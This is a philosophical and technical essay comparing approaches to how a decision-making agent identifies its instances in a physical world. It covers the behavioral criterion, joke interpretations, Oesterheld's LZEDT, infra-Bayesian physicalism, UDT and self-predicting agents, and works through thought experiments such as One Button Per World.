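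Putnam and Searle were arguing about whether a mind could be nothing more than a computation. The behavioral criterion requires less, because the agent already has a particular program in mind and wants to know which objects produce the same output. But joke interpretations are just as serious a problem for it, and perhaps a more serious one, since an interpretation has to produce only one output and can ignore the steps that lead to it.

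### Restricting the interpretations

David Chalmers replied to Putnam that a real implementation must reliably follow the automaton's rules, as a working computer does even when conditions vary slightly. The rock passed through the labeled states once, but in slightly different conditions it would have passed through others, and the labels would no longer have followed the rules.

Requiring reliability helps less when the program takes no input, as in the single decision the criterion describes. Chalmers himself showed that an object with a clock and a dial can reliably implement any automaton without inputs. Reliability also doesn't rule out the function that ignores the rock, since that function gives the right output in any conditions. Even if the program takes inputs and the rock must respond to what the agent sees, an elaborate interpretation might still recover the input from traces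 of light and heat in the rock and do the rest of the computing itself.

So the restriction has to apply to the interpretation. The blog post *Interpret This* (2019) points out that a computer running WordStar also has absurd interpretations under which it runs Excel. But the WordStar interpretation is vastly simpler, mostly a one-to-one map between the program and the machine. Interpretations of the wall as a word processor, an email program or a computer game would all look roughly alike. Since the same wall serves equally well for all of them, it contributes very little to any of them.

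This suggests a penalty on complex interpretations, like the one Solomonoff induction places on long programs. The joke interpretation of the rock must contain the agent's whole program, which might be a million bits long. A sensible interpretation must specify where in the history to look, which might take 300 bits in a history with 2³⁰⁰ cell states, and include a short rule for decoding what is there, so its penalty is much smaller. But if the agent's program is only 100 bits long, the joke interpretation is the shorter of the two.

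Weights also bring back the problem of degrees. Suppose that in One Button Per World, the agent in world 2 counts as you to a degree that halves with each extra bit her interpretation needs compared with that of the agent in world 1. Refraining is better if that degree is above 2 percent, so you refrain if she needs five extra bits (about 3.1 percent) but press if she needs six (about 1.6 percent). The length of an interpretation depends on the programming language used to write it, and changing the language could easily make a difference of one bit.

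A limit on computing time seems more promising. The LessWrong post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* rejects these thought experiments on grounds of computational complexity. A similar limit on the behavioral criterion would require that reading an output take far less computation than producing it. A function that runs the agent's program fails this requirement. A quick function that always returns "press" meets it, but the agent can't be certain in advance that the function's output will match its own. The time limit and the early comparison therefore each exclude a function that the other allows, and together they exclude the rock.

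A time limit on interpretation works only for agents that think for a while. A thermostat's decision takes one comparison, and no interpretation could take far less time than that. Someone also has to choose what counts as "far less". Still, a short limit removes the worst cases without requiring an agent to know its own hardware in advance.

### An earlier search for agents in a cellular automaton

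Two years before the behavioral proposal, Oesterheld (2015) had tried to find agents in physics for an ethical purpose, in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy the preferences of all beings as far as possible. Stating it for a cellular automaton requires specifying which patterns of cells have preferences and what those preferences are.

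His answer was to let every pattern count. A structure, in his terms, is an assignment of states to a finite set of cells, and it exists at some time step i. A utility function u gives a value to each possible history of the world. The degree to which u belongs to the structure is a probability given by Bayes' theorem:

$$P(u \mid str@i) = \frac{P(str@i \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(str@i)}$$

Here P(str@i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser trying to maximize u would have put that structure there at that time. P(u) is a prior that favors simple utility functions. The welfare of a structure is the average value of the actual history over all utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. The ethical goal is to maximize the sum of welfare over all structures and all times. For a meaningless lump of cells, most of the weight should go to constant utility functions, which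 assign every history the same value and so don't affect any choice.

The formula gives little weight to far-fetched readings, for two reasons. Anyone can invent a utility function that a given rock satisfies perfectly, but the function will usually be complicated, so P(u) will be small. A goal that almost anything would serve also gets little weight. Entropy increases with or without a particular organism, so a chooser who wanted more entropy could have picked any of a great many structures, and the probability of picking that organism is low.

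Something like the second defense could apply to the behavioral criterion. The function that ignores the rock and runs the agent's program would work equally well on a puddle or an empty patch of grid, so a match under it is no evidence about the rock. An interpretation tailored to the exact state of one rock could evade this test, but the tailoring would make it longer and so subject to a simplicity penalty.

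The two proposals differ, however, in how they treat identical structures. The 2015 formula includes the time step so that identical structures at different times can have different preferences, each about its own welfare. The behavioral criterion would group identical deciders together whenever their outputs are sure to match. This difference is reasonable, since the welfare of two copies can matter separately even when they make a single decision.

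The earlier method is also of limited use for decision theory. Oesterheld acknowledged that it is incomputable, that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the sum, and that its priors are subjective. Fully defining P(str@i | u) also seemed to him to require first settling how a rational agent should decide. An agent that used the formula to find itself would therefore need a decision theory first, but it can't get a recommendation from EDT or CDT until it knows where it is. The behavioral criterion avoids this circularity because an agent can compare two outputs without knowing whether either is rational.

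## Rival ways to place an agent in its world

The behavioral criterion compares the agent with one process at a time, so someone must first pick out a process and decide how to read its output. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel begin with the whole physical world instead. In their theory, a world runs the agent's program if the world would look different had the program returned a different output.

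### Why a bridge can cost more than physics

The theory addresses a complaint about the length of hypotheses. For a robot with a camera, bridge rules must translate quantum fields into pixel values and motor signals back into physics. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more bits to describe than the laws of physics. If an agent prefers short hypotheses because nature's laws are simple, most of the length of its hypotheses would then come from describing a camera.

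One reply is that a thousand extra bits matter little, since Solomonoff induction overcomes such a penalty after fairly few wrong predictions. Kosoy and Appel answer that it can hurt practical learners much more. In one of their examples, an agent gets a reward only for entering the right password. Each extra digit adds a few bits to the description but multiplies the number of possible passwords by ten, so a six-digit password can take a million attempts.

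Kosoy described another problem, besides length, to Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Someone might throw a towel over the robot's camera, so the agent could consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels turn black, at which point a constant of nature changes. The agent has to take this exception seriously because it is very short when stated in pixels, though it would be enormous when stated in particles, since it would have to describe the camera. This seems to me the stronger half of the complaint, because no amount of data from an uncovered camera counts against the exception.

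Kosoy and Appel also worry that a mind in some hypothetical universe could deceive the agent by simulating its surroundings and making the bridge from the simulation to the agent's percepts very simple. The agent might then become almost certain that it lives in the simulation, and the simulator could use this to steer it into an irreversible action. Removing the bridge penalty doesn't rule out such attacks, but the false hypothesis no longer starts with an overwhelming advantage.

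### The bridge transform

A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about physics and computation. The set Φ contains the possible physical histories, and each hypothesis can use its own Φ. Γ contains every way of assigning outputs to programs. Only one assignment is mathematically correct, but an agent that hasn't run a program doesn't know which. The two parts of the belief depend on each other. For example, if your computer is running a program, you know the screen will show the program's output before you know what that output is.

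The agent's belief is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a plan by the distribution under which the plan does worst. Kosoy calls this approach infra-Bayesianism and developed it for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the world completely. Here, the approach lets the agent leave its own output undetermined. To consider what happens if its program returns 0, the agent keeps only the distributions in which the program returns 0.

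The bridge transform takes such a belief and adds a component:

$$\Phi \times \Gamma \;\longrightarrow\; \Phi \times 2^{\Gamma} \times \Gamma$$

Here 2^Γ is the set of all subsets of Γ. The new component is the subset of assignments that the physical history leaves open. If a program has the same output in every assignment in that subset, the history determines its output, and the program counts as running.

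Suppose a lamp lights up with probability 0.9 if a program returns 1 and with probability 0.3 if it returns 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 on "lit" and 0.1 on "dark", or 0.4 in total, so the program is running with probability at least 0.6. If the lamp lit up exactly when the program returned 1, the distributions would not overlap and the program would certainly be running.

The agent finds itself by applying this test to its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. In Kosoy's example, the agent checks whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares the world in which its program, given a red room, raises the left hand with the world in which the program raises the right. If the two worlds differ physically, the hypothesis predicts a red room. The agent takes responsibility for a copy only if the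 world actually ran the past that the copy remembers, so it ignores a copy created with false memories.

This improves on matching actions in the case of the red and green lamps. In the green world the program's input is "green", which doesn't match the observation of an agent that sees red. The same problem returns only if the hypothesis already links the program's outputs for red and green, because then its action in the green room also reveals what it would do in the red one.

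Unlike a threshold on agreement, the test also measures dependence. With two actions, the guaranteed probability that agent 2 runs your program equals the change in her probability of pressing when your output changes. This is 0 for the two agents who usually press, but independently, and 0.8 for the pair whose choices are strongly linked. A rock and a machine with a jammed button both fail the test because they would look the same whatever your program returned.

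Stranger cases also pass, such as an agent who always does the opposite of what you do, because her action reveals your program's output. A sealed note with a reliable forecast of your choice passes too, even if its writer never ran your program. These results are harmless if the aim is to find everything that varies with your decision, but awkward if running the program is supposed to mean having your experiences. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge a related artifact, in which a selfish agent can count a simulated loss as its own if someone simulates the agent in a situation that never otherwise arises.

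### What the transform costs

The transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the physics might reveal a computation that a coarser one missed. This restricts what the agent can value. Under what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, running more computations can never make an outcome worse. For a selfish agent, this means that death is the worst possible outcome, extra copies never make things worse, and only the best-off copy matters, so a world with one copy in bliss and another in agony is as good as a world with only the first.

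Kosoy and Appel call this odd and think that humans have preferences that violate it. Their leading guess is that humans are not perfect physicalists. They also consider changing the mathematics, but the change they describe would spoil how the transform behaves when the agent moves to a more detailed description of physics. I find the principle a serious drawback in a theory meant to locate the agent.

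The dispute between halfing and thirding doesn't arise in the theory, because the theory doesn't count how many copies share the same history. Kosoy defends this with the example of two servers running the same program. They look like two copies in separate rooms, and perhaps also side by side. But if a single computer calculates every byte twice to catch errors, it's unclear whether it is running two copies or one.

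A version of Oesterheld's doubt that there is a fact about which programs a process runs also remains. If the agent's hypothesis includes a mathematical fact, the transform treats that fact as physically manifest, even though it may be only the agent's opinion. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the world, so the world does contain the fact once the agent has learned it, and that another agent who knew this should agree. They consider the question unsettled and propose trying to prove an agreement theorem.

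The agent must also know its own source code. AIXI is uncomputable and has no source code, so it has no obvious physicalist version. The published theory covers finite sets, and Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved that their agents learn faster than Cartesian ones.

They do not discuss One Button Per World. Their definitions suggest that you would refrain if the agent in world 2 were certain to do whatever your program does, because world 2 would then run your program. A small doubt about whether she would do the same would change little. If she agrees with your program with probability 0.999 and each action is equally likely, world 2 runs your program with probability at least 0.998. Under the strict behavioral criterion, the same doubt excludes world 2 from consideration.

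### An imaginary copy in every world

In *Naturalized induction*, Oesterheld tried to do without a bridge. Since it can be unclear which worlds contain the agent, his variant of EDT, called LZEDT, adds a non-physical copy of the agent to every world model. He calls this copy a logical zombie, or l-zombie, after Benja Fallenstein's concept. The agent then reasons as if it were certainly the l-zombie. The l-zombie is a useful fiction, and LZEDT does not assume that such things exist.

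Every world now contains someone who makes the agent's observations, so those observations don't rule out any world. The l-zombie can't push anything, but its choice is evidence about what physical agents do. In One Button Per Agent, LZEDT refrains from pushing for the same reason as ordinary EDT.

In One Button Per World, let each world have probability 1/2, and suppose that the agent in world 1 always does what the l-zombie does. Let d be the amount by which the l-zombie's pressing raises the probability that the agent in world 2 presses. The value of pressing, compared with refraining, is

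$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(50d) = 0.5 - 25d$$

If the choices always match, pressing is worth −24.5. According to Oesterheld, LZEDT never presses here, even if world 2 very obviously contains no implementation of LZEDT. If the agent in world 2 runs a visibly different program but tends to choose as you do (d = 0.8), pressing is still worth −19.5, even though you can see that you are not that agent.

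"Never" depends on that tendency. If a falling branch pressed the button in world 2, d would be 0 and pressing would be worth 0.5. The agent refrains whenever d exceeds 2 percent. A world with no correlated agents can keep a high probability under LZEDT without affecting the decision, because nothing the l-zombie does is evidence about what happens in that world. Worlds with many closely correlated agents matter more. Oesterheld thought this gave reasonable answers to anthropic problems without a separate rule for counting observers.

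LZEDT is therefore unusually updateless. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor asks you for money after a coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid you a larger sum, but only if you are someone who pays when asked. An ordinary EDT agent refuses to pay because it already knows how the coin landed, while an LZEDT agent pays. Many people accept paying in this case, and an EDT agent would modify itself to pay if it could do so before the toss. But an LZEDT agent also doesn't update on the fact that it exists. Oesterheld found this often counterintuitive, and thought precommitment was the best justification even for ordinary updatelessness.

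Oesterheld was unsure how to judge his own device. It avoids the bridge problem, but he conceded that one could also see it as a very wrong bridge, which maps the agent onto fictions instead of its real instances. Part of the difficulty also remains, because to calculate d, the agent needs beliefs that connect the abstract output "press" with what a pattern of cells does. It no longer has to label any pattern as itself, but it needs something like Kosoy and Appel's joint belief about physics and computation.

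CDT doesn't work with the l-zombie, because the l-zombie has no physical effects and so every action has the same causal value. One could redefine causation so that the l-zombie "logically causes" the choices of the agent's physical instances. Oesterheld believed that most people at MIRI preferred a theory of this kind in 2017. But one would again have to decide which processes are instances of the agent, a problem that MacAskill raised as an objection to functional decision theory.

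### Whether updateless decision theory already did this

A commenter on the post argued that updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, had already solved the problem. The commenter wrote that UDT was originally a variant of EDT in which the "action" is the fact that a certain source code implements a certain policy, a complete map from inputs to outputs. An agent that conditions on this fact doesn't have to locate itself in the world first. The commenter preferred the evidential version for its simplicity, and thought LZEDT was more complex without being clearly better.

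Oesterheld replied that he knew UDT avoided bridges, and listed three differences:

- UDT had no full formal specification, as far as he knew, because it left its counterfactuals to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". LZEDT seemed easy to specify, given a solution to naturalized induction.
- LZEDT is not logically updateless, so it does update on mathematical facts.
- LZEDT chooses a single action and does not explicitly search for the best policy.

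The condition in the first item weakens it considerably, since the l-zombie was supposed to remove the need to solve naturalized induction. Oesterheld also conceded that an evidential version of UDT should be easy to specify.

The third difference matters for the red and green lamps, where pressing is worth 1 in the red world and −50 in the green one. An LZEDT agent that sees red and believes it would act the same way on seeing green still values pressing at −24.5. An agent that compares whole policies chooses to press only on red, which is worth 0.5, over never pressing (0), always pressing (−24.5) and pressing only on green (−25). Comparing policies therefore fixes a fault that LZEDT shares with the behavioral criterion.

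Oesterheld did not claim much novelty for LZEDT, which he thought was equivalent to the most natural evidential form of logical decision theory, an idea people at MIRI had at least considered. But he had come to it by a different route. Others had mostly rejected EDT because of "medical Newcomb problems", in which a choice is evidence of a disease it does not cause, but he did not accept those objections.

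This earlier post was also more visibly influential. Demski and Garrabrant drew on it in their survey, whereas Treutlein's link to the October proposal went unanswered. They also touch on the question the proposal was meant to answer, writing that if a second robot runs the same code, you might think you control both robots or only your own, depending on how you draw the boundary around "yourself". They treat this as part of the wider problem of reasoning about actions one doesn't take.

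### Agents that predict their own actions

The self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues also use EDT. After a history h, each of their "universes" λ gives a probability to the agent's next action a, and then to the percept that follows. The agent updates on its own action as it would on any other evidence:

$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

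Here w(λ | h) is the weight of the universe before the action, and ρ(a | h) is the weighted average of the action's probability over all universes.

Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has two equally likely universes. In one, you and your opponent each cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. If you cooperate, the probability of the first universe rises to 0.9, and your opponent's probability of cooperating becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If you defect, your opponent's probability of cooperating becomes 0.18. CDT would leave it at 0.5 either way.

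These agents prefer short descriptions, which already favors hypotheses in which others resemble them, so nobody has to tell them which others do. Suppose that describing an agent's policy takes 1,000 bits and describing its environment takes another 1,000. If the environment contains a similar agent, the two descriptions can share code, and describing both together might take only 1,100 bits, a saving of 900. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always links beliefs about the policy and the environment in this way, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong. The behavioral criterion takes the agent's beliefs about matching outputs as given, and this link is one possible source of them.

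The approach of Meulemans and colleagues does not locate the agent in physics, because the designer fixes the possible actions and percepts in advance. A universe that generated these symbols by simulating a cellular automaton would still need the kind of bridge that Kosoy and Appel criticize for its length. Meulemans and colleagues also set aside cases in which the environment modifies the agent's policy, so the magnet that flips one of AIXI's memory cells is still a problem.

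They do not discuss One Button Per World. Their class of hypotheses contains every computable universe, including one that takes its symbols from the agent in world 2. If she has seen what you have seen, that universe fits your history and remains a possible hypothesis, whatever program she runs. With equal weights, equal tendencies to press and payoffs that arrive as rewards, you would presumably not press the button.

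Conditioning on one's own action creates another problem, which LZEDT shares. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 cannot work out what would follow if it did, because the calculation divides zero by zero. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by assuming a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every history and action has a nonzero probability. But an agent may still believe that taking the $10 would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, in which case it never takes the bill and never finds out whether it was right. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some such beliefs make that policy look best.

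The table sets these approaches beside the behavioral criterion, for two worlds that are equally likely beforehand.

| Approach | What the agent needs | Choice in One Button Per World |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral criterion | Beliefs about whether outputs match, and a way to read outputs off physics | Refrains if certain that the agent in world 2 would choose alike; otherwise presses |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Its own source code, and a joint belief about physics and computations | No published answer |
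| LZEDT | Beliefs that connect the l-zombie's choice with physical histories | Refrains |
| Embedded Bayesian agents | Fixed sets of actions and percepts, and a prior over universes | No published answer |
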